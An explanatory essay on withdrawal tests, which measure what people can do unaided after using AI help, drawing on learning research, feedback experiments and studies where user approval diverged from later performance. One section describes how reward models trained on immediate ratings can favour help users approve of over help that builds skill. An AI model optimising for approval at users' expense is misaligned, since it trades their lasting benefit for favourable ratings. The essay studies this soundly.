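# Testing People Without AI After They Have Used It: Welcomed Help and Later Unassisted Performance

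## What a withdrawal test measures

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises a trial with about a thousand Turkish high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than those who practised without one. When all the students then sat an exam unaided, the chatbot group scored 17% lower.

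A withdrawal test measures what people can do alone after a period in which they had AI help. Researchers have given such tests to students, programmers and online volunteers, and have made a looser before-and-after comparison of doctors who perform colonoscopies. The results bear on whether people welcome help that leaves them less able, and on what that would mean for companies that train their AI assistants on users' reactions.

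*Assisted performance* is how well someone does a task while the AI is available. *Unassisted performance* is how well the same person does the same kind of task without it. *Approval* is a user's favourable response at or near the time of help, which may be a rating, a stated preference, a report of having learned something, or a return for more help. *Realized benefit* is what the help did for the person, including its later consequences. It is the hardest of the four to determine, because a poor exam score matters much more to a student who needs the mathematics next year than to someone who only wanted one worksheet finished.

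Fan puts part of this into symbols. Y is the immediate output, such as the problem answered or the essay drafted. K₀ and K₁ are a person's unassisted capability before and after a period of use, and the change is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. A company can observe Y in millions of its chatbot's conversations and still learn nothing about ΔK, because K can be observed only when the person works without the tool. Random assignment makes K₀ about equal across groups, so a difference between the groups in K₁ is also a difference in ΔK.

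In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran a short version of the test with 354 online participants. One group worked through twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get one. They then removed the assistant without warning, and participants had to solve three more problems alone. A control group did the same fifteen problems without an assistant. The whole session took about thirteen minutes, so the test came moments after the help ended. A test given days or weeks later can produce a different result, for reasons psychologists had studied for decades before chatbots existed.

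### Doing well in practice and learning

In their review *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) distinguish performance from learning. Performance means the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge that an instructor can observe during practice or straight after it. Learning is the relatively permanent change that supports retention over time and transfer to new situations. They claim that performance can improve without learning, and that people can learn without their performance improving.

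The older finding is that learning can occur without any visible gain in performance. In 1930, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for seventeen days. Some rats found food at the end every time. Others found none until the eleventh day, and until then they made about as many errors as rats that never got any. After they found food, their errors immediately dropped to about the level of the regularly fed rats, which showed that they had been learning the maze all along.

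The opposite case, good performance with little learning, is the one that matters for AI help. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a study in which people learned to find the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group practiced one shape at a time, and the other practiced the shapes in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group solved more a week later. Baker's 1968 experiment on physical guidance is an even closer parallel to AI help. Participants learned to follow a target with a joystick, some with another person guiding their movements. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group was ahead, and the guided participants did no better than people who had only watched.

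Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for the pattern in which harder practice produces more lasting learning. The theory he developed with Elizabeth Bjork explains it by separating two properties of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily the memory comes to mind now, and storage strength is how well it is connected to everything else the person knows. Performance in the moment depends on retrieval strength. The theory's key assumption is that studying adds less storage strength the higher retrieval strength already is. A student who has just read a worked solution can recall it easily, so rereading it adds little storage strength. If she comes back after a break and has to reconstruct it, she will make more mistakes, but the effort will add more.

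Experiments on testing fit this account well. In work by Roediger and Karpicke, people read prose passages and then either reread them or tried to recall them without feedback. Five minutes later, the rereaders remembered more. After two days and after a week, the people who had practiced recall remembered more, even though they had gone back over only what they could recall, roughly 70% of the passage. Someone who tested them only after five minutes would have chosen rereading, the worse method for remembering the passage days later.

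A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it, though. Someone who tries to recall a passage and remembers none of it has practised nothing. Wrong answers can still help. People who guess the partner of "whale" in a word list, almost always wrongly, and then see that the answer is "mammal" remember the pair better than people who simply read it. Learning seems to depend on making an attempt and then reaching the answer, whether by recalling it or by seeing it. Fan applies this to AI, arguing that if the effortful parts of a task help form skill, an assistant that does them by default removes opportunities to form it. This argument is plausible and gives a reason to run withdrawal tests, but it does not settle how they will come out, since an assistant could also help a learner past a difficulty they could not have overcome alone.

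### Where the design comes from

The clearest precedent for giving people help, removing it and then testing them is research on motor skills. Psychologists studied "knowledge of results", information given after a movement about how close it came to the goal. For a long time, the evidence seemed to favor more feedback, or more precise feedback, because it improved performance and sped up progress during practice, but those gains did not show that people had learned more.

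In a 1984 review, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter objected that almost nobody had checked whether differences in practice scores reflected learning. Schmidt and Shapiro explain the problem in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (1988). During practice, people who get frequent feedback differ from people who get little both in what they have learned so far and in how much information they have at that moment. Practice scores mix the two, so the experimenter waits until temporary effects have worn off and then tests everybody without feedback. Any gap that remains should reflect learning. Schmidt and Shapiro were working for the US Army, and their example was marksmanship. A soldier may train with excellent information about every shot and then have to shoot through dust and smoke, unable to see whether he has hit anything.

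The 1984 review also gave rise to the guidance hypothesis. *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, 1994) presents a version in which feedback helps learners who use it to reduce their errors and harms those who come to rely on it. According to a conference abstract, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, feedback research has since then been central to the field's shift towards testing people about a day after practice.

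In one of Schmidt and Shapiro's own experiments, 72 undergraduates learned to move a slide along a track in exactly 1,000 milliseconds, reversing direction twice on the way. Each made 140 practice movements and eventually saw their time for every one on a graph. One group saw their time after each movement, and the other three saw theirs in summaries of 5, 10 or 15 movements. The withdrawal test was thirty movements without feedback, after ten minutes and after two days. The main measure was how far a person's average time was from the target, |x̄ − 1000|, which reflects a consistent tendency to move too fast or too slowly but not the variation between movements.

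During practice, the group that saw each result immediately had the smallest average error, at 22.3 milliseconds, compared with 31.8, 48.4 and 52.1 for the groups given summaries of 5, 10 and 15 results. The ten-minute test showed no reliable difference. After two days the order had reversed, and groups that had practiced with longer summaries made smaller errors. Group averages ranged from 25.6 to 50.6 milliseconds. (The paper gives the smaller figure to the immediate-feedback group, but this contradicts the first half of the same sentence and the later discussion, so the two figures are almost certainly swapped.) The difference was only just statistically significant, F(3, 64) = 2.8.

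Schmidt and Shapiro suspected that students whose results were delayed learned to sense their own errors while they waited. Students with immediate feedback never needed to, and on the later test they seemed to drift off target without noticing. Scatter did not differ reliably between the groups, which fits this guess better than the idea that some students had learned a steadier movement.

A companion experiment by Schmidt and Shapiro found no clear benefit from less frequent feedback. Earlier studies had held the number of feedback messages at ten and varied the number of trials, so the group with feedback on a tenth of its trials had also practised ten times as much. Schmidt and Shapiro instead gave two groups 102 trials each, one with feedback every time and the other with feedback every third time. The group with less feedback did slightly better after two days, but the difference was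 far from significant. Carolee Winstein, then a doctoral student in the laboratory, continued the work, and in 1990 she and Schmidt published a set of experiments that researchers still cite in this debate. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) count the first of these experiments among the studies in which feedback on every trial did not harm learning.

The wider evidence is no stronger. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of less frequent feedback during practice, soon after it or later, and no significant change between those points. They also judged the studies severely underpowered, meaning far too small to detect effects of a realistic size. The textbook reversal could therefore still be real for some tasks, but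 nobody has shown it robustly.

The motor-learning experiments show why studies of AI need a test without help and why its timing matters, but they don't justify assuming that help which raises performance now must lower it later. At least one withdrawal test of an AI assistant found the opposite. Fan cites a supervised trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with most of the gain still there a week later.

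### Two designs with similar names

Two other study designs are already called "withdrawal" designs, and in both, if people get worse when the treatment stops, that is evidence that the treatment works.

Psychologists and special educators use single-case withdrawal designs, often called ABAB designs. They observe one person without a treatment (A), introduce it (B), take it away and bring it back. If a child interrupts lessons less often whenever a reward scheme is running and more often whenever it stops, that pattern is evidence that the scheme causes the improvement. This reasoning depends on the effect disappearing when the treatment is removed. If the scheme taught the child something lasting, behaviour would stay improved in the second A phase, and the design could not show that the scheme was the cause. In a withdrawal test of AI help, by contrast, the researcher hopes the improvement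 will last.

In a randomized withdrawal trial of a drug, all the patients first take the drug. Researchers then randomly assign half of those who respond well to continue and half to switch to a placebo without knowing it. If the placebo group relapses sooner, the drug was having an effect. The trial compares people who still have the treatment with people who have just lost it. The AI studies instead compare people who had AI help earlier with people who did not, and test all of them without it. To copy the drug trial, a researcher would let half of the chatbot users keep the chatbot during the exam. That half would presumably do better, which would show that the chatbot helps while people have it, but assisted performance had already shown that.

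### What a rating can contain

Developers train assistants partly on human judgments of this immediate kind. People compare two responses to the same request, or rate a single one, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which assigns each response a score r. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The developer adjusts the scores so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model then scores new responses from the assistant, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original assistant. K₁ enters this process only if someone measures it and includes it. A student who rates a session on Monday can judge whether the explanation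 was clear and whether the homework got done. If the exam is on Friday, her rating can reflect at most her forecast of the result. Two sessions that seem equally good to her will therefore get the same rating, even if one would lead to a much better exam result.

Forecasts may not be good enough, because people can't always tell which help is teaching them something. Bjork (1999) warned that performance during training can mislead learners. For example, Baddeley and Longman trained British postal workers to type the new postcodes, some in long daily sessions and others in shorter sessions over more days. The workers with shorter sessions retained the skill better, but they were less satisfied with their training because they felt, correctly, that they were falling behind the others during it.

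## Skill loss, forgone learning and the after-effect of removal

The 17% deficit in the Turkish mathematics trial is a gap between two groups of students who sat the same exam. It could mean that the students who practised with the chatbot forgot part of what they knew, or that both groups learned a good deal and the chatbot group learned somewhat less. Reports of withdrawal tests often switch between these readings, partly because "deskilling" can mean either. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, use the word both for eroding skills that people already have and for undermining skills they are still acquiring. They treat the score on an unaided fractions test as a measure of deskilling, but the procedure they describe has no fractions test before practice, so the score cannot show whether a participant got worse.

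### Three comparisons

Suppose a group of people practise with an AI and later take a test alone. Y is their average score while they have the AI, U₀ is their average score alone before they start, and U₁ is their average score alone afterwards. The label (AI) marks the group that had the assistant, and (C) marks a control group that practised without it. U is a score, whereas K in Fan's notation is a capability, and a score can change for reasons other than capability.

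- The removal gap is Y(AI) − U₁(AI), the same people's score with the AI minus their score without it. The causal question behind it is how much having the AI adds to their performance at that point.
- The change since the pretest is ΔU(AI) = U₁(AI) − U₀(AI). It shows whether people do better or worse alone than they did before. The causal question is whether the AI made them so, which this subtraction cannot answer by itself.
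- The group difference is U₁(AI) − U₁(C). Its question is whether practising with the AI, rather than without it, changed how well people later do alone.

Suppose two groups of students average 50 on a pretest. During practice, the AI group averages 90 and the control group 60. Then both groups work without AI, and the AI group averages 62 and the control group 70.

A newspaper could truthfully report that the students' scores fell by 28 points when they lost the AI, and the company that makes the assistant could truthfully report that they had gained 12 points since the pretest. A teacher deciding whether to allow the assistant would want to know that they finished 8 points behind students who never had it. The students lost no skill, but they forwent some learning. Since the two groups started level, this 8-point gap is also the difference between their gains: ΔU(AI) − ΔU(C) = 12 − 20 =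 −8.

Experienced workers might average 80 alone before the AI arrives, 90 with it, and 74 alone a year later, while comparable workers without the AI stay at 80. The group difference of −6 is about as large as the students', but here it is −6 − 0. The AI users lost skill but missed no learning, since the controls did not improve.

| | Students | Experienced workers |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, before: both groups | 50 | 80 |
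| With the AI: AI group | 90 | 90 |
| Alone, after: AI group | 62 | 74 |
| Alone, after: control group | 70 | 80 |
| Removal gap | 28 | 16 |
| Change since the pretest, AI group | +12 | −6 |
| Group difference | −8 | −6 |

The two harms can also occur together. If the control workers had improved from 80 to 85 over the year, the AI users would be 11 points behind, of which 6 would be skill loss and 5 forgone learning.

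An experiment with logic puzzles resembles the students' case. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested 124 people alone, gave them twenty minutes of practice, and tested them alone again. In each puzzle, participants had to put six objects in the right order. During practice, some could have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object in exchange for a deduction of a fraction of a point, and others had no AI. On average, every group became faster at placing objects correctly. People without AI gained 1.95 correct objects per minute, those with the larger deduction gained 1.66, and those with the smaller deduction gained 1.32. Forgone learning would produce this ordering, and there was no sign of average skill loss. The evidence is weak, though. The difference between the smaller-deduction group and the group without AI reached only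 p < 0.10 on a one-sided test, and final accuracy did not differ between the groups. The smaller-deduction group did take longer, at about 112 seconds per puzzle compared with about 92 for the group without AI.

### What each comparison can mislead about

The 28-point drop is the largest difference in the students' column, but it is the least useful for judging what anybody learned. If an upgraded assistant raised practice scores to 98, the gap would grow to 36 points even though the students would still score 62 alone. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) calls a more carefully defined version of this gap Tool-Removal Cost. Trattner warns that, despite the name, it measures what the tool adds while people have it, not lost skill or psychological dependence.

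The gap is hard to measure accurately, even as a measure of what the tool adds, because people usually have the AI first and lose it later. By then they may be tired or have improved with practice, and the later problems may be harder. Trattner's study of people checking health claims had this problem. In a short test after practice, participants judged four claims with the AI and then four more without it. Accuracy dropped by about 19 points with one version of the assistant and 28 with another, but Trattner notes that the order of the test could account for some of the drop. Researchers can address this by choosing at random which claims each person judges with the AI.

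People still use assisted scores to predict unassisted ones. Wu and colleagues tried this with a regression that predicted final speed from practice speed. It overestimated the final speed of people who had asked for AI help by 0.22 correct objects per minute on average, and underestimated that of the others by 0.15. A manager who had seen only the assisted work would tend to make the same mistake.

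The change since the pretest avoids this problem, since people work alone both times, but it also includes the effects of everything else that happened in between. If the scores of the workers without AI had also fallen from 80 to 74, because the second test was harder or the department had become busier, the AI users' change would still be −6, and researchers with no control group might attribute all of it to the AI. Critics raise a similar doubt about the study of doctors who perform colonoscopies because, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

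In their second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues added a pretest of three easy one-step problems. People who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final test than on the pretest, while the control group scored 1 point higher. The drop alone does not establish skill loss, because the researchers designed the pretest to screen out people who could not do basic fractions, not to match the final test in difficulty. Comparing the two groups is more informative because both took the same tests, but the people who asked for answers chose to do so and may have differed from the controls in other ways.

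The difference between groups depends on what the control group does with its time. Trattner gives an example in which people score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it, and 60% after an unrelated activity. The AI users score the same as people who practised alone and 10 points higher than people who did not practise, so practising with AI did teach them something. Counting forgone learning as a harm assumes that the person would otherwise have practised. For a student who would have stopped studying without a chatbot, the relevant control group is the one that did the unrelated activity, which scored lower than the AI users.

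### Why random assignment helps, and where it stops

Each participant has two possible later scores, one after practising with the AI and one after practising without it, but a researcher can observe only one of them. If a coin flip decides who gets the AI, the two groups should be alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else before practice begins. The control group's average then estimates what the AI group would have averaged without the AI, and the difference between the two averages estimates the average effect of being assigned the AI.

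Random assignment alone does not isolate the AI's effect in the other two comparisons. It determines who practises with the AI but not when in the session they have it, so the removal gap can't be separated from the effect of task order. The AI group's change since the pretest includes any change that would have happened without the AI, which the researcher can account for by subtracting the control group's change.

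Random assignment also keeps the comparison fair only if the groups stay as assigned. Liu and colleagues' first experiment weakened this safeguard by excluding people with low practice scores, because the AI could raise those scores. Dropouts can cause the same problem in a longer study.

The estimate is also the effect of being offered the AI, which some people never use. Almost a third of the participants in Maier and colleagues' basic AI group never used the assistant. If half of the students in the worked example had never used theirs, an 8-point deficit for the whole group would mean a 16-point deficit among those who had, assuming that the offer alone had no effect.

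A more serious limit concerns what happens at the test itself. Random assignment makes the groups alike before practice. It cannot make them alike at the start of the final test, when one group has just lost its assistant and the other has lost nothing. Suppose that a score is the sum of capability and everything else that affects performance on the day: U₁ = K₁ + E₁, where E₁ includes willingness to try, surprise and the distraction of a changed screen. Then

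U₁(AI) − U₁(C) = [K₁(AI) − K₁(C)] + [E₁(AI) − E₁(C)].

The experiment estimates the total deficit in unassisted performance. A deficit of 8 points could be 8 points of missing skill, or 3 points of missing skill and 5 of annoyance. The AI users could even have learned 2 points more than the controls, then lost 10 to the shock of the assistant's removal. Random assignment is good evidence that the AI condition caused the deficit in all these cases, but only missing skill is forgone learning. A short-lived drop caused by removing the help is a removal after-effect, and the person may do better the next morning without having learned anything new.

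### Design features that separate the causes

A pretest keeps researchers from mistaking forgone learning for skill loss. It also lets them exclude people who lack the basics before AI help can hide that. Longer pretests can detect more. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people solve board-game puzzles with an assistant and then without one. Before people used the assistant, the study measured their ability only by their opening move, their confidence in that move, and their rating of their own skill at the game. These measures can identify an expert in a study meant for beginners, but they are much too coarse to show that someone has become slightly worse.

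Both groups should take the same final test, or a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for a difference in skill. Comparing each person's scores before and after is harder, because people may remember repeated items and new items may be more difficult. Trattner recommends rotating matched sets of items, so that some people start with the set that others finish with. Any difference in difficulty then averages out.

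The problems should also be new to everyone. Someone who has just watched an assistant solve 5/6 − 1/3 may remember the answer but be unable to subtract any other pair of fractions. Maier and colleagues changed the numbers and kept the operations. Li and colleagues used two puzzles for Connect Four, one of their two games, that both depended on play in the central columns but had different best opening moves. These puzzles and problems test near transfer, the use of a skill on a new problem of the same kind. Far transfer, such as using a method for checking health claims on a claim about climate, requires separate items. A researcher could miss real learning by testing only far transfer, or overstate how widely it applies by testing only near transfer.

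Liu and colleagues gave the control group a sidebar and later removed it, so that any distraction from a missing panel should affect both groups. In the second fractions experiment, the sidebar showed worked solutions to the pretest problems and disappeared before the final test, as the AI did for the other group. In a reading experiment, it held test-taking tips. But the controls had already seen the solutions in their sidebar, so losing it can hardly have felt like losing an assistant that solved everything they asked. The design rules out the change in layout as an explanation better than it rules out disappointment. A closer match might give controls a calculator and then take it away, although the calculator would have its own effects on learning.

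Liu and colleagues took the AI away without notice, while Maier and colleagues removed the surprise by telling participants before practice that they would take the final test unaided. Maier and colleagues' AI users then got 62% of the test right and the control group 65%, which was not a significant difference. This result can't be attributed to the warning, because the two studies also used different assistants. The experiment also didn't show that the groups were equal, since the confidence interval on the odds of a correct answer ran from 58% lower in the AI group to 51% higher. Another problem for researchers is that a warning can change how people use the AI, because those who expect a test may ask for fewer answers and pay more attention to explanations. A warned test is therefore a good model of a student preparing for an exam, while an unwarned test is closer to the situation of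 a worker whose system crashes.

Supervision, or proctoring, keeps people from using AI on a test meant to be unassisted. If AI users consult a chatbot during the test, the measured deficit shrinks or disappears, and if the controls do, it grows. Fan reports that Rismanchian and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, students on an online learning platform improved on unsupervised measures and declined on supervised ones. Online experiments mostly rely on asking participants not to cheat and asking whether they did. Maier and colleagues excluded 11 people based on such a question, which identifies only those who admit to cheating.

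A delayed test gives irritation at losing the assistant time to wear off, as the temporary effects did in the motor-skill experiments, although people may also practise in the meantime. Trattner suggests waiting one to two weeks, and longer where people will use the tool for years. However, some participants drop out during the delay. In his study of health claims, 474 of the 552 people who began returned after about eight days. If the people who struggled most without the AI were the least likely to return, the delayed test would make the AI look better than it was.

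### Hard cases

A complete novice has no skill to lose. Suppose she scores 0 before practice and 30 after practising with an AI, but would have reached 60 by practising without it. Her own scores show only improvement, so detecting the 30-point shortfall requires a control group. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as easier to detect because earlier assessments had shown that the trainee was competent. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the novice's failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling", a term it attributes to Berzin and Topol, and adds that an experienced clinician can be a novice for a particular kind of case. The definitions therefore have to apply to a person and a skill together, since a surgeon may lose one skill through using an AI while failing to acquire another.

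A learner can meet the definition of skill loss by scoring below her pretest, even if she had no skill to lose. Suppose a novice guesses on yes-or-no questions and gets 50% right. An unreliable assistant then teaches her a false rule, and her score falls to 30% when she applies it. Berzin and Topol call learning something wrong from an AI "mis-skilling". A total score can't distinguish mis-skilling from forgetting, but the pattern of wrong answers might, because someone who has learned a false rule will repeat the same error.

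It is hard to choose a starting point for measuring skill loss in an expert who is out of practice. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes skill decay in experts from hindered development in learners, and illustrates decay with a study of airline pilots by Casner and colleagues. The pilots had trained to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers flying highly automated aircraft. Their instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact. Their thinking skills had declined much more, and they lost track of where the aircraft was or failed to notice and handle instrument faults. A single overall score would not have shown this difference.

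The pilots' training is good evidence that they once had these skills, but it does not show how much they would have kept without automation. That depends on what they would have done instead. Suppose a pilot's score falls from 80 to 74 while she uses automation, colleagues who fly by hand stay at 80, and colleagues who stop flying fall to 68. She scores 6 points lower than if she had flown by hand and 6 points higher than if she had stopped flying. Now suppose researchers first test her after years of disuse, when her score has already dropped to 68, and she still scores 68 a year later. She has lost nothing since the pretest, but if hand-flying practice would have brought her back to 78, she has forgone 10 points of relearning.

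A person may also score poorly because they can do the task but decline to try. On a test that counts a skipped problem as a failure, the score is the share of problems attempted multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. In the student example, if the AI group attempts 80 of every 100 problems and solves 62, while the control group attempts 92 and solves 70, the success rates on attempted problems are about 78% and 76%. The AI group's whole deficit could come from being less willing to try. It could also partly reflect lower ability, because people tend to skip problems they expect to get wrong, and some of the skipped problems would have been failures anyway.

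Incentives help distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of motivation. Liu and colleagues told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty and that pay did not depend on their score, so someone who was bored could skip questions without losing money. Wu and colleagues paid 18 cents for each puzzle solved in the final phase, slightly more than in the earlier phases, which gave people some reason to try. A researcher could also raise the payment for a randomly chosen half of each group. If the AI users' deficit disappeared at the higher rate, they had the skill all along but had needed a reason to use it.

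## What users' approval of help tracks

People can show approval of an AI assistant in several ways, and they know different things each time. Suppose a student uses a chatbot for a set of statistics problems. When she decides to use it, she has only her expectations and her memory of earlier sessions. When she rates a response, she has read it and can tell whether it is clear and to the point, but she may not be able to tell whether it is right, because she asked about something she didn't know. When she chooses between two responses, she can notice what one lacks. But both are attempts at the same request, so her choice can't show whether she would have been better off solving the problem herself.

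At the end of a session with a chatbot, nobody knows better than the student whether she enjoyed it. She can also say whether she learned anything, but that is partly a prediction about how she would do without the chatbot, which she hasn't tried yet. Her return the following week is the only one of these responses likely to reflect an unassisted result, because she may have taken a quiz in the meantime. It is also the hardest to interpret. She might come back because the chatbot taught her well, or because it taught her nothing and she still can't do the problems.

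Measures of users' approval can disagree. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) compared general-purpose AI with TestCompass, a tool that recommends what students should test in their software and leaves them to write the tests. Students rated the general-purpose AI more helpful, but they were not significantly more willing to recommend it, and their tests did not cover significantly more of the software's requirements. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), cybersecurity students compared an AI tutor with human teaching assistants. Of those who made the comparison, 58% rated the AI worse for understanding concepts and 61% rated it worse for clearing up confusion. When they described its advantages in their own words, they most often mentioned that it was always available, so a high number of sessions could reflect convenience rather than good teaching.

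### Felt learning in a physics class

The clearest experiment on whether students can tell how much they have learned compared two ways of teaching physics, without chatbots. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) studied 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of each course, they randomly split the students between two rooms for two class meetings. At the first, on static equilibrium, one room had a polished lecture in which the instructor solved example problems while the students filled in the answers. The other room had the same handouts and problems, but the students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor gave them the same solution. At the second, on fluids, the rooms swapped methods.

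At the end of each meeting, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a twelve-question test. Students reported 0.56 standard deviations less learning after the active classes than after the lectures, but scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the tests. Because the researchers assigned the methods at random and kept the materials the same, the difference in method most likely caused both results.

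Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistook the smoothness of the lecture for learning. Students who agreed that the instructor "was effective at teaching" reported about half a standard deviation more learning. In interviews, students said they took this statement mainly to mean clear explanations, good organisation and a smooth flow. Once the researchers accounted for students' responses to it, the teaching method no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. Fifteen of the 17 students interviewed about the classes found the active ones disjointed. Students in the active classes noticed what they could not do, while students at the lecture could follow every step without finding out whether they could have produced any of them.

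An assistant that writes out a full solution on request is a bit like the lecturer in this experiment, which is why researchers who study AI tutors often cite this line of work. However, the experiment did not measure what students retained, because the test came minutes after the class. Students who already knew more physics also judged their learning more accurately. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial, medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that people who have finished a degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning, but say the subject matter could also explain the difference.

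Students' feelings about a method can also change. Near the start of a later physics course, the instructor spent twenty minutes explaining that students can learn more from classes that take more effort, even if those classes feel worse. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said they felt more positive about the effectiveness of active learning. Either the talk or a semester of experience could have changed their minds.

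### Ratings of calculus professors

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), Carrell and West studied professors' effects on students beyond a single course. They used records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses and then requires them to take later courses in mathematics, science and engineering. Introductory calculus professors used the same syllabus and exams. For each exam question, one professor marked every student's answer, so a lenient grader could not raise the scores of his own class alone.

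Carrell and West estimated each professor's "value added", meaning how much better or worse that professor's students did than their backgrounds would predict. They estimated it for the calculus course and for the later courses that built on it. They then ranked the professors on both measures and on how students rated their "effectiveness in facilitating my learning". The ratings correlated at +0.36 with value added in the calculus course and −0.31 with value added in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

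The students seem to have rated their professors on the benefit they could see. They knew how they were doing in calculus, but they had not yet taken the engineering course that would expose gaps in their understanding. Carrell and West can only speculate about why some professors' students did well in calculus and badly afterwards. Less experienced instructors' students did better in calculus and worse later, and those instructors may have taught more closely to an exam that every professor saw in advance.

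The effects are small, though. A professor one standard deviation above average in later value added raised students' later scores by only about 0.05 standard deviations. If we treat −0.31 as an ordinary correlation, we would expect students of a professor rated one standard deviation above average to score about 0.31 × 0.05 ≈ 0.016 standard deviations lower in later courses. The direction is also uncertain. Ratings on all six questions that Carrell and West report were negatively related to later value added, but three of the six results were significant only at the 10% level. In the abstract of their earlier working paper, which covers all subjects, Carrell and West call ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement, a weaker claim than saying that good ratings go with worse results.

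### Estimating one's own score with ChatGPT

The physics and calculus students were judging something they could not yet see. Researchers led by Aalto University in Finland tested an easier judgment, whether people know how well they have just done on a task with an AI's help. Their study, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in February 2026, used logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools. According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, about 500 people took part and half used ChatGPT. The researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-estimates, so participants had a reason not to overrate themselves.

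*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which describes two experiments with 246 and 452 participants, reports that people using the AI scored about 3 points above a normative baseline, a benchmark for how people usually do. They overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. They were right that they had done well, but their overestimate was larger than the apparent gain from the AI. People who knew more about AI were more overconfident. Most participants sent ChatGPT one prompt per question, often just the question, and accepted the answer, so they did little of the reasoning that might have helped them notice a mistake.

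People also tend to overestimate themselves without AI, so the 4-point overestimate can't all be attributed to ChatGPT. The participants didn't take a later test without AI, so the study can't show whether they learned anything. It does make high accuracy ratings less convincing, because someone who wrongly believes that ChatGPT solved a problem may rate the response as highly as if it had.

### Studies with both approval and later scores

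Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, measured approval and later unassisted performance in the same people. In their supervised trial, which Fan cites, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers chose at random which students could use AI.

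Of the students who used it, 88% called it somewhat or very helpful. Students with access rated their enjoyment of the task 0.58 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, although this lead and the difference in enjoyment fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. On average, students welcomed the help and seem to have learned more with it.

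But when the students rated their own knowledge of the topic after the learning session, those with access to AI gave themselves almost the same score as the control group. They did not notice their gain, while students in the physics experiment felt that they had learned more from the method that taught them less. In both cases, how much students felt they had learned was a poor guide to which group had learned more.

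At the end of the second session, Contractor and Reyes asked everyone how much AI access had changed, or would have changed, their score on that day's test. Students who had been allowed AI guessed a gain of 3.0 percentage points on average, close to the estimated effect of 3.9. The control group guessed 25.5. More than 80% of students at the college already used AI, so never having tried it can't explain the control group's optimism. But they hadn't used it for this task and then been tested without it. This suggests that people may decide to use a chatbot based on badly inflated expectations, and that a withdrawal test might help correct them. Individual students may still misjudge how much AI helped them, though, because the average guess can be accurate even when many guesses are not.

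A developer also can't learn much from the 88% figure about which users benefited in the longer run, because almost all of them called the help useful. A minority had the AI do the work for them, and a week later their unaided essays were no better than the control group's.

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 people use one of four versions of an assistant to understand an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. People who used the standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but had the lowest measured learning. Those who used a version that gave guided hints learned the most, without a proportional increase in frustration. If the groups were about equal in size, only about 21 people used each version, so a larger study could easily change the ranking.

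Experts may also be unable to pick the best teaching by looking at it. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 paid student volunteers on new questions modelled on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Participants took an unaided test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then immediately took another unaided test. Separately, 51 expert tutors compared pairs of lesson plans written by different AI tutors, and the researchers converted their choices into scores with the kind of formula that developers use to fit reward models. Some AI tutors that did poorly in these comparisons still produced learning gains comparable to those from human tutoring.

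How much students used the tutor was somewhat more informative, at least in mathematics, where students who sent more messages did more correct practice, and those who did more correct practice gained more. The verbal section showed no significant links of this kind. The researchers did not assign anyone to send more messages, so keener students may have both written more and learned more. Still, the mathematics result is a reason not to treat heavy use as a bad sign in itself, since some of it is practice.

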